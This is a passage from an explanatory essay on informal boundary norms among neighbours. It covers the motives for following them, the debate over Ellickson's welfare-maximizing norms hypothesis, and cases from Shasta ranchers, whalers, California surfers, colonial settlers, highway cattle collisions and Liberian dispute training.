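A person has internalised a norm when breaking it would trouble him even if nobody found out. If a rancher's guilt at letting his cattle roam is as bad for him as losing g dollars each season, he keeps the boundary when c ≤ g + δh. With c = $20 and h = $50, guilt of g = $10 lowers the minimum δ at which he keeps it from 0.4 to 0.2. Once g reaches $20, he mends the fence even if the neighbour is a stranger, it is the last season and nobody would find out.

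Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, tested a similar question in 40 countries. Research assistants handed supposedly lost wallets to employees of hotels, banks and other institutions, and the researchers counted how many emailed the owner. According to the University of Michigan, 40 percent reported a wallet with no money, and 51 percent reported one with a small sum. The rate was 72 percent for a large sum, which the researchers tried in only three countries. In 38 of the 40 countries, people were more likely to report a wallet with money than one without.

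A selfish employee who will never meet the owner should be most tempted by the fullest wallet. Maréchal's explanation is that people don't want to see themselves as thieves, which is harder to avoid when they keep more money. The employee, who works at a known desk, could still face later consequences and might think the owner of a full wallet is more likely to come back and ask. But to explain the result, that fear would have to grow faster than the temptation.

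China came last in the study, and a team of more than 100 staff and students from 14 Chinese universities repeated the test at 500 places in ten cities. Owners received an email for only 27.4 percent of the wallets, but the team got 77.8 percent of them back, according to NetEase's news report *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do the Chinese rank last for honesty?"). The low email rate may have more to do with email use than with honesty, since participants in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (2025) said they were much more likely to put a WeChat contact than an email address on their belongings.

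Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn replied by comparing employees who had emailed with those who had only kept the wallet and handed it over, to see which behaviour was the better sign of honesty. The answer matters more for ranking countries than for judging whether people respect a stranger's property, since an employee who locks the wallet in a drawer until somebody comes for it has not taken it.

Returning a lost wallet takes less effort than mending a fence all winter, and some respect for others does depend on whether they know who we are. Wolitzky describes an experiment by Habyarimana and colleagues in Kampala, Uganda, in which people chose how much money to share with another person. When the recipient couldn't tell who had made the offer, people were as generous to other ethnic groups as to their own. When the recipient could tell, they gave substantially more to their own group. The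 interpretation is that people expect members of their own group to hold them to account, an explanation closer to Kandori's labels than to conscience.

### What the field cases can tell apart

Shasta's ranchers gave moral reasons for controlling cattle, but the landowners who explained why they let small losses go all pointed to the long run. Dick Coombs said it "isn't right" to get free pasture at a neighbour's expense, and Pete Schultz, a lawyer who also ranched, said a cattleman was "morally obligated to fence" even in open range. On overlooking small losses, Schultz said, "I hope they'll do the same for me."

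People's stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives, and a norm that people first followed because it benefited them could easily become a moral rule. Still, it makes sense that letting a loss go would depend more on meeting again than controlling one's cattle does. Letting a loss go is a favour the other person can return only in future dealings, while controlling cattle also protects people who have nothing to offer in return.

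Returning stray cattle is the closest parallel to returning a lost wallet. Ranchers who take an unfamiliar animal to the auction yard free of charge are helping an owner they can't identify, so they can't expect that particular owner to return the favour. The law and the brand discourage them from keeping the animal, but nothing stops them from asking for payment for its feed. Either they think asking would be wrong, or they trust that somebody else will do the same for their own cattle.

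The convention best fits the early plains, where an occupied valley was worth little more to a newcomer than the next empty one and was not worth a fight. Once the plains had filled and steer prices had risen, newcomers no longer gave way, as the game predicts when the value of the land (v) grows and the cost of a fight (k) does not. Reciprocity can also explain the change, because companies big enough to pay for their own roundups had less to fear from their neighbours.

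In the whaling experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the "rude" groups of students played as many rounds together as the "civil" groups but raided far more. This is some evidence that meeting again doesn't fully explain respect for boundaries. The difference might have come from conscience, or from what students had learned in earlier rounds to expect from each other.

Nearly all the field cases concern people who were bound to meet again, could see who owned what and had grown up with the norm. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in these cases. Their predictions differ in situations that the fieldworkers seldom recorded.

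| Situation | If he fears how neighbours will respond | If he follows the convention | If he thinks trespass wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rancher has sold his land and leaves in spring | He lets his cattle wander | He still avoids land whose owner would fight | He still controls his cattle |
| Nobody could trace the trespass | He lets his cattle wander | He lets them wander if no owner is there | He still controls them |
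| The grass becomes worth more than a fight costs | He controls them if he expects to stay long enough | He takes the grass | He controls them unless the gain outweighs the guilt |

*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* reports a laboratory experiment on the departing rancher's situation. Players do not know in advance how long the game will last, but before each choice they learn whether the current round is the last. A player who still cooperates in the last round must have some motive other than strategy, while one who stops only then may have been acting strategically.

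Shasta County has records that would allow a similar test. The brand inspector can match most strays to an owner, and deeds show when land changed hands. A researcher could compare how often each rancher's cattle strayed in his last year on the land with how often they had strayed before. The comparison would have to count strays per head, because a rancher who is leaving may already have sold part of the herd.

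## Do the norms of close-knit groups serve everyone's welfare?

Fear of the neighbours, habit and conscience can make people follow a wasteful boundary norm as readily as a useful one. Ellickson's central claim, as he put it in his 1989 article on whaling, is that members of a close-knit group tend to develop, "for the ordinary run of problems", norms that maximise their wealth, meaning those with the smallest sum of transaction costs and deadweight losses. In *Order Without Law* (1991) he replaced wealth with welfare, which is why the claim is usually called the welfare-maximizing norms hypothesis.

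The 1989 version counts only wealth, meaning things with a price, such as hay, whale oil or an hour's labour. The 1991 version counts welfare, which also includes things without a price, such as leisure or a good name. The change matters for customs like Shasta's preference for repaying damage in kind. If a neighbour spends an afternoon replanting $10 worth of tomatoes, the afternoon looks wasteful under the 1989 version unless it prevents some hidden loss. Under the 1991 version, the goodwill it creates can justify the time. This makes the later version more plausible but harder to test, because nobody can measure the goodwill.

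Ellickson limits the claim in three ways. The group must be close-knit, so that every member can sanction the others. The ranchette owners of Oak Run had little power over Frank Ellis, so the claim does not cover how they would share the range with him. The problem must also be an everyday one that keeps coming up, like a stray cow or a lost whale. Where to dam a shared creek is decided only once, so the members get no chance to learn from the decision or even out the losses. Finally, some rule must already secure the members' basic rights. Otherwise a norm that let a rancher seize a farmer's field would count as increasing welfare whenever the rancher could earn more from the field than the farmer could.

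### The steps of the argument

Ellickson's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Members expect to keep dealing with one another, so each can reward or punish the rest.
2. News travels, so members learn who did what.
3. Members can tell, at least roughly, which rule for an everyday problem wastes less.
4. Each member comes out ahead under the less wasteful rule over time, because he is sometimes on one side of the problem and sometimes on the other, or because the others make it up to him.
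5. Members therefore approve of people who follow that rule, punish people who break it, and drop rules that do worse.

There is good evidence that Shasta's ranchers and New England's whaling captains had the power and information to enforce their norms. Charny (1996), in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, explains why other neighbours may have less power. Traders can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him again, but a farmer whose crops catch fire from a passing train's sparks has no trade with the railway to withdraw. Stray cattle can also harm someone who doesn't trade with their owner, so the victim needs some other tie to the owner, such as a shared water supply, to have any power over him.

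Some rules are easier to judge than others. Anyone can see that $10 of grass is not worth a day's argument, but no whaler knew how many whales escaped under each custom. In *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey of the field, McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) imagine a people who treat malaria by bleeding the patient. These people may have tried quinine bark, found that it did not always work, and settled on bleeding as the best cure they knew. They then stop experimenting, so they never discover the mistake.

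How much each member gains from a custom depends on how often he does the work and how often he benefits from it. Suppose that closing an open gate costs a passer-by $1 of time and saves the herd's owner $20 of searching. If ten neighbours each close ten gates a year and have ten of their own closed, each spends $10 and saves $200. But if one family lives beside the road and does all hundred closings for the other nine, it spends $100 to save them $2,000. The custom is still good for the group, but the family has no reason to follow it unless the others compensate it in some other way. Ranchers can do this by keeping a mental account across water, fences and favours.

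The weakest step is the last, in which better rules displace worse ones. Caplan called the lack of an economic theory for this the book's only weakness, and David Friedman made a similar complaint in Reason. Because competition between whole societies would take centuries, while whalers seemed to adjust quickly to new prey, Friedman proposed competition between small groups instead. In his account, a few people who are honest with each other prosper, others join or copy them, and groups with similar norms merge.

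The norm that spreads this way may not be the best one. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2001), in *Competing norms and social evolution*, used evolutionary game theory to explain why the fittest norm often differs from the efficient one. As an invented example, suppose neighbours pair up at random to mend fences together. If both turn up, each gains $10, but someone who turns up alone gains nothing. Someone who stays on his own side and mends what he can gains $7 whatever the other does. Joint work is better for everybody, but it pays an individual only if his neighbour is more than 70 percent likely to turn up. If six in ten people turn up, they average $6 and start to switch to working alone.

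*Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996) reaches a more hopeful result. If people usually choose their best reply to what others do, but sometimes stick with what they did before or make mistakes, they arrive in the long run at rules that are efficient and fair. But the paper treats the choice of rules as pure coordination, in which people must agree on a rule to deal with each other at all. In the fence example, working alone would pay $7 only if the neighbour also worked alone, and nothing otherwise. Joint work then pays better once more than 41 percent of people do it, so a district where six in ten do would keep it. Better norms therefore have the best chance where nobody can do well by ignoring what the neighbours do.

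### Could any custom count against it?

Nobody measured the costs that the hypothesis depends on, so a clever analyst could find a saving behind almost any custom. Ellickson grants that an explanation made after the event risks being "too pat", and that successful predictions would be more persuasive. He doubts that an analyst could have predicted each fishery's exact custom, but says the hypothesis would have let the analyst rule out many others, such as letting a ship pull away another crew's whale.

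This answer has some merit, since a hypothesis that rules nothing out would be empty. But Ellickson already knew that whalers had not used the rules on his list, and most of those rules would look foolish to any whaler. A harder test is to predict which of several sensible rules a group will choose. Wilson and colleagues ran such a test with their computer game, and their students did not switch to the rule that suited faster prey.

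Eric Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, describes three ways to judge whether a rule is efficient without measuring its benefits. The first is to ask whether rational people chose it under conditions that would lead them to the best rule for everyone. The second is to ask whether it would survive competition with other rules, in a process known to favour good ones. The third is to check whether it matches an economic model of efficient behaviour. Ellickson's account of whaling relies mainly on the third method, which leaves the analyst the most freedom to choose a model that fits. Charny recommends looking at how people made the norm, because there is no reliable way to measure its efficiency. If a small, well-organised group made it, he would expect it to favour that group.

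### Norms that nobody can easily change

Posner, an American law professor, argues that even close-knit groups often have inefficient norms, because members fail to get everything they could from cooperation. He blames hidden information, strategic behaviour and moral tradition. A cattle example, again with invented figures, can illustrate all three.

Suppose custom requires a rancher to keep his herd off a neighbour's field, which costs him $20 a season. New electric wire would let the farmer keep the herd out for either $5 or $15, depending on the ground. The farmer knows which, but the rancher thinks both are equally likely. Either way, together they would save money if the farmer did the work and the rancher paid him.

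If the rancher offers $15, the farmer will accept in either case and the rancher saves $5. If he offers just over $5, he saves almost $15 but has only an even chance of acceptance, so he saves about $7.50 on average. He therefore makes the low offer. A farmer whose cost is $15 refuses, and the rancher spends $20 on work that could have cost $15. Even a farmer with the lower cost might refuse in the hope of a better offer. The rancher might also never ask, because he thinks, as many in Shasta did, that a man ought to control his own animals.

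Changing the custom for everyone would be harder still. Posner points out that a fairly small number of politicians, who meet often, can pass a statute, while a norm changes only when many people start, more or less unconsciously, to react differently to the same conduct. McAdams and Rasmusen report a related argument by the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. Parents teach many norms to children, who then feel guilty about breaking them, so the norms have to be simple and are hard to revise. Children learn never to break a promise, for example, rather than to break one only when that would do more good than harm.

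One reply from Ellickson's defenders is that Posner's argument is weakest where neighbours know a lot about each other, and the hypothesis applies only there. A rancher who has crossed the farmer's land for thirty years probably knows whether the ground is rocky. This reply preserves the hypothesis but limits it to such neighbours.

Another reply is that the law might do no better. McAdams and Rasmusen note that an inefficient norm does not prove that a law would be efficient. Posner himself says that people help make norms directly but not statutes, and he describes the economists' argument that interest groups lobby for laws that transfer wealth to them. Wyoming's Maverick Law, which cattlemen passed for their own benefit, is an example. Caplan adds that if learning the law is too much trouble, people will ignore a better statute as they ignored the old one. This is a serious objection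 to legal reform in Shasta, where even judges and insurance adjusters got the trespass rules wrong.

Posner's *Law and Social Norms* (2000) gives another reason why wasteful norms might last. He argues that people follow many norms to signal that they are patient, and so will be reliable partners in future dealings. Suppose nine in ten neighbours are reliable, and a good name is worth $50 a year to them but only $20 to the others. Custom expects everyone to spend $30 worth of time on some useless show of neighbourliness. Reliable people do it and end up $20 better off, while the others don't do it.

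If the custom disappeared, and people treated every neighbour as nine-tenths trustworthy, a reliable person would get $45 and an unreliable one $18. Everyone would be better off, unless spotting the unreliable ones saved people more than the custom cost. But a reliable person would be worse off if he alone stopped following the custom, because he would save $30 and lose a reputation worth $50.

This trap arises only with the right numbers. If the show cost $15, unreliable people would put it on too, and it would reveal nothing. *Norms and Signals*, an essay on Posner's book, argues more generally that several conditions must hold at once, and that they probably do so less often than Posner contends. McAdams and Rasmusen warn that signalling models can explain practically any behaviour if the analyst picks the right assumptions. In one of their examples, employers pay married workers more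 because steady people are more likely to marry. If steady people enjoyed marriage less than others did, staying single would signal steadiness instead. Posner's theory of norms is therefore as easy to fit to the facts afterwards as Ellickson's.

### Members who lose

Even if a norm maximises the members' total welfare, some of them may be worse off. A custom that is worth $100 to a rancher and costs the ranchette owner next door $60 raises the total by $40. The ranchette owner may get something back in other dealings, but if there are none, he loses the $60. Yngvesson had this kind of neighbour in mind when she questioned whether Shasta's residents were equal enough to be close-knit.

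A defender could reply that someone with so little power is not a member of the close-knit group. That follows from the definition, but it makes the claim too easy to satisfy, because a neighbour whom the norms treat badly would not be counted. To avoid this, a researcher would have to decide who belongs to the group before finding out how its norms treat each person.

Even when members have equal power, a norm can make the group worse off. McAdams has described "nosy" norms, which regulate conduct that hardly affects anyone else, such as whom a person marries. Suppose eight members of a group would each pay $2 to see everyone conform, and the other two would each pay $20 to be left alone. The norm makes the group $24 worse off, but eight people can easily enforce it against two. The force of gossip depends largely on how many people take part, so it can give too little weight to a few people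 with a lot to lose.

### Outsiders who pay

A norm can benefit every member of a group and still reduce total welfare. Suppose it gives each of ten members $10 and costs each of 200 outsiders $1. The members gain $100 and the outsiders lose $200, so total welfare falls by $100.

If bargaining were free, as the Coase theorem assumes, the outsiders would pay the members between $100 and $200 to give up the norm. Even at the lowest price, each outsider would gain only 50 cents, so the deal fails if taking part is more trouble than that is worth to them. A single person who lost the whole $200 would have good reason to contact the members. The outsiders also can't rely on gossip or shunning, because the members don't depend on them.

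Ellickson recognises this problem. McAdams and Rasmusen describe him and Robert Cooter, another leading writer on norms, as optimistic about norms that affect only a group's members and pessimistic about norms between groups. The whalers' customs helped crews catch whales efficiently, but this left few for later whalers. Maine's harbour gangs catch more lobsters partly because they push other fishers onto more crowded grounds. Cattlemen's associations saved grass for their members by shutting out newcomers who had the same legal right to graze it.

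The whalers themselves also had reason to care about future catches. Ellickson notes that they could have set quotas or protected females and young whales, but did neither. One possible reason, he suggests, is that setting the right quota would have required them to understand well how whales breed and to monitor catches worldwide, which governments or trade associations can do better than groups that rely on gossip. Another is that New Englanders may have gained from killing the whales quickly, before ships from Japan or the southern United States could catch them.

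If the first explanation is right, norms are a poor way to manage some problems. The second keeps the hypothesis intact by counting only the welfare of New England's whalers. Friedman's explanation is simpler. Two captains can benefit from agreeing on who owns a harpooned whale even if nobody else follows the rule, but limiting the total catch helps only if everyone does it. The American fleet had over 700 ships at its peak. If a captain spared a young whale worth $1,000, and it later brought $3,500 to some ship in the fleet, his average share would be about $5, so he would have no reason to spare it even though the fleet as a whole would gain.

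### Who gets the good waves in California?

Surfers cannot use up the waves, but they can easily crowd a surf break, a place where the waves break well enough to ride. Locals at some Californian breaks try to keep strangers away, although nobody owns the waves. Joiner (2016), in *In California, Old School and Newbie Surfers Are Clashing*, reported that a group called the Bay Boys had been driving other people from Lunada Bay, near Los Angeles, since the 1970s, and had built a stone "fort" along the only path to the water. Surfing violence can also start between people who are not strangers. Nazer (2004), in *The Tragicomedy of the Surfers' Commons*, describes a severe beating of the former world champion Nat Young that began with an argument over who had priority on a wave.

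In *Quality and the Commons*, Kaffine (2009) examined whether locals defend a surf break more strongly when its waves are better. The answer isn't obvious in advance, because it depends on how much locals and strangers each value better waves. He compared 86 breaks along the coast of southern California and found that a 10 percent increase in quality went with a 7 to 17 percent increase in the strength of the locals' informal property rights.

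The direction of causation is clearer here than in Maine, where a gang might catch more because it defends its ground, or might defend its ground because the ground is rich. Chasing strangers away does not improve the shape of a wave, so exclusion cannot be the cause of a break's quality. But Kaffine compared different breaks rather than following the same ones over time, so the best breaks might differ in other ways that make locals more protective. The study also measures how strongly people exclude others, not whether exclusion does more good than harm.

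Another invented example shows that exclusion could do either. Suppose eighteen surfers can choose between a good break and an ordinary beach. A session at the beach is worth $2 to each surfer, and a session at the good break is worth $20, less $1 for every surfer in the water. If anyone may come, people keep arriving until the good break is no better than the beach, which happens when all eighteen are there.

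| Surfers at the good break | Enjoyment for each of them | Total for all eighteen surfers |
|---|---|---|
| All eighteen | $2 | $36 |
| Three locals only | $17 | $81 |
| Nine surfers | $11 | $117 |

Three locals who chase off everyone else raise the total from $36 to $81. The others lose nothing, because crowding had already reduced their enjoyment to what they could get at the beach. But if the locals' threats cost more than $45 in total, open access would be better. Nine surfers at the break would be best. Six newcomers would each gain $9 and the three locals would lose a total of $18, so a fee of a little over $3 from each newcomer would make all of them better off. The locals are unlikely to sell admission to a public beach, so they keep too many people out.

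### When should a court follow a custom?

In Ghen v. Rich, the Cape Cod case about the finback whale, the judge upheld the local custom and gave two reasons to think it worked well. A large industry had grown up under it, and it had the "general acquiescence of a whole community interested to dispute it". The second reason is especially useful because people who found whales on the beach could have made more money by ignoring the custom. At a surf break, by contrast, agreement among the locals gives a court no evidence of whether strangers accept their claim.

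Scholars disagree about how far judges should defer to group norms. Cooter would have courts enforce a norm if the incentives that produced it were good. Posner thinks that statutes and judge-made rules are often better than group norms and can help to correct them. But McAdams and Rasmusen report that he also saw a case for leaving groups alone, since a law meant to protect members can make membership less valuable and so weaken the group's hold over them. Under Charny's approach, a court would be more suspicious of a custom that an organised minority had created for everyone else.

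Lisa Bernstein, who studied the American grain trade, argued against turning business customs into law. Traders may be flexible while on good terms but still want a strict reading of the contract when they fall out. If a court treated Shasta's custom of overlooking small losses as a legal duty, for example, a farmer who had ignored ten stray cows might lose the right to complain about the eleventh. Farmers who knew this would have reason to make a claim for the first one.

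A court can respect a custom without enforcing it, and this is usually the safer choice when the custom harms only the group's members. If it also harms outsiders, the case for deferring to it depends on whether they had any say in it. If they had none, the court should at least refuse to help members enforce it against them.

Officials sometimes defer to a custom by not interfering. In Chicago, whoever digs a parking space out of the snow has a customary claim to it, although the street is public. McAdams and Rasmusen quote Mayor Daley's advice to drivers who might take a space somebody else cleared: "This is Chicago. Fair warning." The custom gives people a reason to clear the snow, so even drivers who don't live on the street may gain from it. But the custom works less well if a few hours' digging reserves a space for weeks.

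Trying to change a custom is riskier than refusing to enforce it. In *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (1999), Richard Posner and Rasmusen explain that the difficulty of changing a norm depends partly on what keeps people to it, such as guilt, shame or punishment by others. They conclude that governments can do only a limited amount to promote good norms or suppress bad ones, because the effects of intervening are so hard to predict.

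## When do boundary norms fail with strangers, newcomers or high stakes?

Shasta's ranchers and New England's whalers had mostly grown up with the same ideas about property as their neighbours, and few of their losses could ruin anyone. Customs have worked much less well where neighbours had learned different rules, where many of them had just arrived, or where one accident could do more damage than years of favours could make up for. Governments that struggle to change a custom may find it even harder to start one between people who have never shared any.

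### Stray animals in the British colonies

Ellickson found too little nineteenth-century evidence on stray animals to use, but he suggested that old diaries, letters and newspapers might contain more. The historian Peter Karsten was already collecting such material for a study of law in the lands that British emigrants settled between 1630 and 1910. In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden* (1998), he used it to test the theories of Coase and Ellickson. His sources included farmers' diaries from Ontario, a sheep owner's letters from New Zealand, newspapers, court cases and other historians' work on places from Massachusetts to New South Wales.

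Where settlement was well established, Karsten found many people who behaved like Shasta's ranchers. Charles Tripp, who ran a sheep station on New Zealand's South Island, needed about sixty miles of boundary fence. In December 1867 he sent his neighbour, Captain Jollie, a stiff "formal application" to share the work on their common boundary. Jollie agreed within a week, and Tripp replied with a promise to make the fencing trip pleasant. On another occasion, a neighbour's rabbit killers mistook one of Tripp's huts for their employer's and burned it down, killing the mule tied to it. Tripp offered them the use of his huts and mules, and asked only that the neighbour share the cost if they destroyed any more.

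Boundary norms often worked less well during the first generation or two of settlement. In July 1842, William Oliver quarrelled with a man named Toomy about cattle on Toomy's farm in eastern Ontario. Toomy fetched a gun and told Oliver to keep off. Oliver kept coming, and Toomy shot him dead. Karsten thinks early settlers fought more because they barely knew each other and did not yet belong to the same families or churches. This fits the reasoning about repeated games, since a man who expects to move on has little to gain from restraint. But unfamiliarity can't explain every fight. In Newfoundland in 1836, two brothers fought when one found the other's horse among his potatoes, and their wives joined in, one with a spade.

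Neighbours of unequal rank could also struggle to settle privately. When William Hovell's cattle got into a convict's wheat in New South Wales in 1824, Hovell offered to pay what the magistrates would have fined him. The convict, Robert Brierson, refused and took him to the magistrates. Karsten counts this as a failure to bargain rationally, but Brierson may have valued a public ruling against a landowner more than the money, or trusted it more than Hovell's offer.

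### Two peoples with opposite rules

Customary settlement failed most often between settlers and the peoples already living there. Massachusetts and Plymouth required colonists to keep their animals out of Native Americans' unfenced crops or help fence the fields, but colonists widely ignored these rules. At Okommakamesit, thirty miles from Boston, Christian Algonquins gave up about 150 acres because English cattle ate everything that grew there. They did not bargain and apparently did not expect compensation. Other groups fought back. After the English ignored their complaints, Abenakis killed the settlers' pigs, both sides took hostages, and in 1688 the quarrel became part of a wider war.

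In 1852, a settler named Bayley asked his Maori neighbours in Taranaki, New Zealand, to pay half the cost of a fence. They refused, so he left his wheat unfenced, and when their cattle ate it he injured some of the animals. The owners asked for compensation, and when Bayley wouldn't pay, they seized some of his household goods and deposited them with a Maori official. A British magistrate eventually awarded Bayley ten shillings. Within a decade, the two peoples were at war in Taranaki, and Karsten thinks quarrels like this one helped cause the war.

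Settlers and Maori each had a workable rule for protecting crops from cattle, but the two rules were opposites. According to the magistrate John Gorst, settlers fenced their crops and let their cattle roam, while Maori left their crops open and tied up their cattle or drove them elsewhere. If a settler's cattle ate £10 of an unfenced Maori crop, he would owe £10 by Maori custom but nothing by his own. Getting even could not end the quarrel, because the two sides would disagree about who started it. If the crop's owner seized goods worth £10, he would think they were even, but the settler would think he had been robbed and might retaliate.

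How Maori and settlers treated each other depended on who could punish whom, as well as on culture. On the South Island, where Maori were a minority, whalers and settlers shot Maori pigs with little fear of punishment. On most of the North Island, Maori outnumbered settlers for about the first thirty years, and their councils fined settlers who killed their pigs. The two peoples did not always disagree about the rule. In 1837, a Maori chief told a missionary that a man who had failed to fence his garden should pay for any pig he killed there, but that trespass on a fenced garden called for compensation. California's lawful-fence rule makes a similar distinction.

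Karsten concludes that Ellickson's theory predicts behaviour well among settled neighbours of one culture, less well on frontiers, and hardly at all between settlers and native peoples. An anonymous reviewer for the journal objected that his evidence was anecdotal, and that economists expect some worthwhile bargains to fail. Karsten replied that he had found very little bargaining between natives and settlers, not just some failed bargains. His material shows how these disputes went wrong, but not how often, because a shooting was more likely than a friendly conversation to leave a record. It doesn't refute the welfare-maximizing norms hypothesis, which covers only close-knit groups, but it does show kinds of disputes that the hypothesis leaves out.

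### Do newcomers learn the customs or wear them down?

Shasta's newcomers shared a language and most of their ideas about property with the ranching families, but they arrived very quickly. Ellickson reports that the census division that includes the foothills northeast of Redding grew from 3,049 people in 1970 to 6,784 in 1980. In twenty-four square miles near the southern edge of the Round Mountain closure, the number of separate properties rose from 145 in 1972 to 295 in 1982. Many newcomers were retirees or young migrants from California's cities. Old residents sometimes described families who had come a generation earlier as "people who haven't been here very long".

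Growth of about 8 percent a year means that roughly a fifth of residents had arrived within the previous three years, even if nobody had left. Suppose that newcomers need three years to learn whose cattle are whose and whom to tell about a bad neighbour. A rancher whose herd wanders across many properties would then face a response from only four-fifths of the people he wrongs. If controlling the herd costs him $20 a season and a response from everyone would cost him $50, this weakens the custom without destroying it, because the discount factor he needs to behave well (the weight he gives future losses relative to present ones) rises from 0.4 to about 0.5.

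Ranchette owners accepted the same customs about damage and small losses as the ranchers, but called county officials far more often. They seem to have learned what neighbours owe each other faster than they learned how to enforce it. They may have been unusually willing to learn the customs, because many had moved to the foothills out of admiration for country life. But a new arrival has few friends who will help to shame a careless owner, so calling an official is the obvious alternative.

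Established residents may see newcomers as a threat to custom even when the newcomers rarely break it. *The Oven Bird's Song* (1984), by the legal scholar David Engel, describes this in a rural Illinois county he called Sander County. Long-time residents complained that people had become too quick to sue over injuries, although such lawsuits were rare. Lawsuits over unpaid debts were much more common but drew far less criticism. Long-time residents thought injured people should bear their losses rather than seek money for them. Engel found that people who sued often had no informal way to reach the other side, because they were outsiders or had little to do with the person who hurt them. He interpreted the complaints as a reaction to social changes that long-time residents found threatening.

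Where almost everyone is a newcomer, neighbours may live peacefully without keeping account of favours and wrongs. *The Moral Order of a Suburb* (1988), by the sociologist M. P. Baumgartner, describes a suburb of New York City where middle-class residents usually did nothing when neighbours annoyed them, or kept out of their way. If they wanted something done, they would often rather have an official deal with it than confront the neighbour. People moved often and had few ties to one another, so they had little power over their neighbours and little reason to fight them.

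This resembles Shasta's custom of overlooking small losses, except that the suburb's residents did not expect a favour in return. A Shasta rancher who let a neighbour's cow stay until the next roundup could later ask for help with a fence, while a suburban homeowner who ignored a barking dog only avoided a quarrel. Avoidance suits people who have little to do with each other, but it would not work for two ranchers whose cattle keep crossing the same boundary.

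Newcomers can also change the law around a custom. Kendall Keller, a Farm Bureau representative in Idaho, told The Seattle Times (*Killed on the range*, 2000) that people unused to rural life had to some extent changed how open-range laws were viewed, and that courts now thought it normal to expect fenced animals to stay behind the fence. In Oregon, a landowner named Patrick Shipsey was convicted of a crime for shooting cattle that had strayed onto his land. Dola's *Examining the Viability of Another Lord of Yesterday* uses the case to argue that western states should abolish or drastically amend open-range laws because they date from a time when the land was vast and nearly empty.

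### Cattle on the highway

A stray cow on a road can cause much more damage than one in a hayfield. Yngvesson notes that collisions in Shasta County often seriously injured drivers and killed some. In the early 1960s, mountain cattle began to appear on Highway 44, the main road from Redding to Mount Lassen. The county board responded in 1965 by closing the range in a strip three miles wide and twelve and a half miles long. The closure was meant to protect drivers, most of whom would never meet the cattle's owners.

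Residents in Ellickson's 1991 book said that in open range "the motorist buys the cow", meaning that a driver who kills an animal pays for it. They thought that in closed range the rancher paid for everything. The law was less simple than either belief. Under a section of California's code quoted in Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Shively v. Dye Creek Cattle Company*, a collision does not by itself create a presumption that the animal's owner was negligent. Loring (1984) explained to highway patrol officers in *Motorists vs. Livestock* that an injured driver might therefore have to prove that the owner had carelessly let the animal stray.

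Two Oregon accidents show how much the legal distinction between open and closed range can matter once people are hurt. La Grande Observer's *Cows on the freeway?* reports that ten of the state's thirty-six counties have declared themselves closed range. In 2018 a trucker died after a bull wandered onto a highway in what was apparently a closed-range zone, and the owners' insurer agreed to pay $500,000. In 2019 a car hit cattle on an interstate highway in open range. Bend Bulletin's *Open range law shields Eastern Oregon ranch from cattle collision lawsuit* reports that the driver and a passenger sued the ranch and got nothing, because the state's Court of Appeals held that the ranch owed them no duty. In Shasta's trespass disputes, by contrast, the type of range made no difference to who paid.

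The two cases fit Ellickson's conclusion in his book that people are more likely to turn to law when they are socially distant, when more is at stake, and when a lawsuit lets them pass the cost on to somebody else, such as an insurer. But two cases cannot establish a pattern, and the facts may have differed in other ways. A highway collision also usually meets all three conditions, so we cannot tell from collisions alone how much each one matters.

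### Why a large loss breaks the mental account

Neighbours can overlook small losses partly because these tend to even out, but large, rare losses don't. Suppose each of two neighbours has a 1 in 500 chance every year of suffering a $50,000 loss because of the other's animals. After one of them suffers such a loss, the chance that the other will have one in the next thirty years is only about 6 percent, so a victim who lets the loss go is very unlikely to be forgiven a similar one in return.

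Neighbours can't settle a $50,000 loss through a mental account of favours either. Suppose staying on good terms saves a rancher $30 a season, and his discount factor is 0.9. His future dealings with the neighbour are then worth $270 to him today (0.9 × 30 ÷ 0.1). If he were selfish, he would replace $100 worth of hay to keep the relationship, but he would give it up rather than pay $50,000. Even a conscientious rancher who did $500 worth of favours a year would need a century to repay the debt.

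Suing also becomes worthwhile when the stakes are high, since it makes sense to spend $10,000 on legal fees for an even chance of recovering $50,000. The claim may do less harm to the friendship than a bill for hay eaten by stray cattle, because an insurer pays it. However, the insurer has no friendship to protect and has good reason to pay only what its customer legally owes. The neighbours then have to find out what the law is, which Shasta's ranchers seldom bothered to do when a cow strayed. Rodger Huffman, Oregon's brand inspection supervisor, often has to explain open range to insurance companies after a collision with cattle, according to Ag Proud's *Different states, different laws for cattle roadway accidents*.

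Boundary norms tend to fail when a loss is large relative to the dealings still to come, whatever its size in dollars. Whales were worth far more than hay, yet American whalers seem to have gone decades without suing over one before the lawsuits from the Sea of Okhotsk. A captain could expect to harpoon many more whales and lose some of them to other crews, so even a loss that large could balance out over a career. A driver crippled by a bull can't expect future dealings with its owner to make up for the loss.

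### Training Liberian villages to settle disputes

The customs of Shasta's ranchers developed without a plan, but in Liberia the government and the United Nations deliberately tried to improve such customs in places where land disputes were common and sometimes violent. Two civil wars between 1989 and 2003 had displaced most of the population. People came home to find others living in their houses or farming their land, and few written records had survived.

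Liberians could take a dispute to chiefs, elders, district officials, religious leaders or the courts, and having so many options made disputes hard to end. In one case, an aid group helped a village plant oil palms on land that a neighbouring village also claimed. Traditional leaders, a district official and a court gave conflicting decisions, and neither village obeyed any of them. Armed men from each village then attacked the other village.

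*How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (Blattman, Hartman and Blair, 2014) tests whether training could help people settle disputes. The 2013 draft describes a land dispute as a waiting contest. Each side holds out for the deal it prefers until the side that loses more from delay gives in. If both knew in advance which side that was, they could settle at once.

Neighbours also gain more from holding out when a deal will last. Winning a strip of land that provides $10 of value a year is worth $10 if the deal lasts one year and $200 if it lasts twenty, ignoring any discount for later years. So although long relationships help neighbours keep an agreement, they can also make it harder to reach one.

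The training taught people to deal directly with the other side, listen, control their anger, look for solutions both sides could accept, and stop taking the same dispute to one authority after another. It also encouraged ordinary residents to mediate between neighbours. Pairs of facilitators lived in each community for two to four months and taught groups of about 35 people for eight days, spread over two months. According to J-PAL's *Preserving Peace in Rural Liberia through Alternative Dispute Resolution Trainings*, the groups included men and women and practised through role play.

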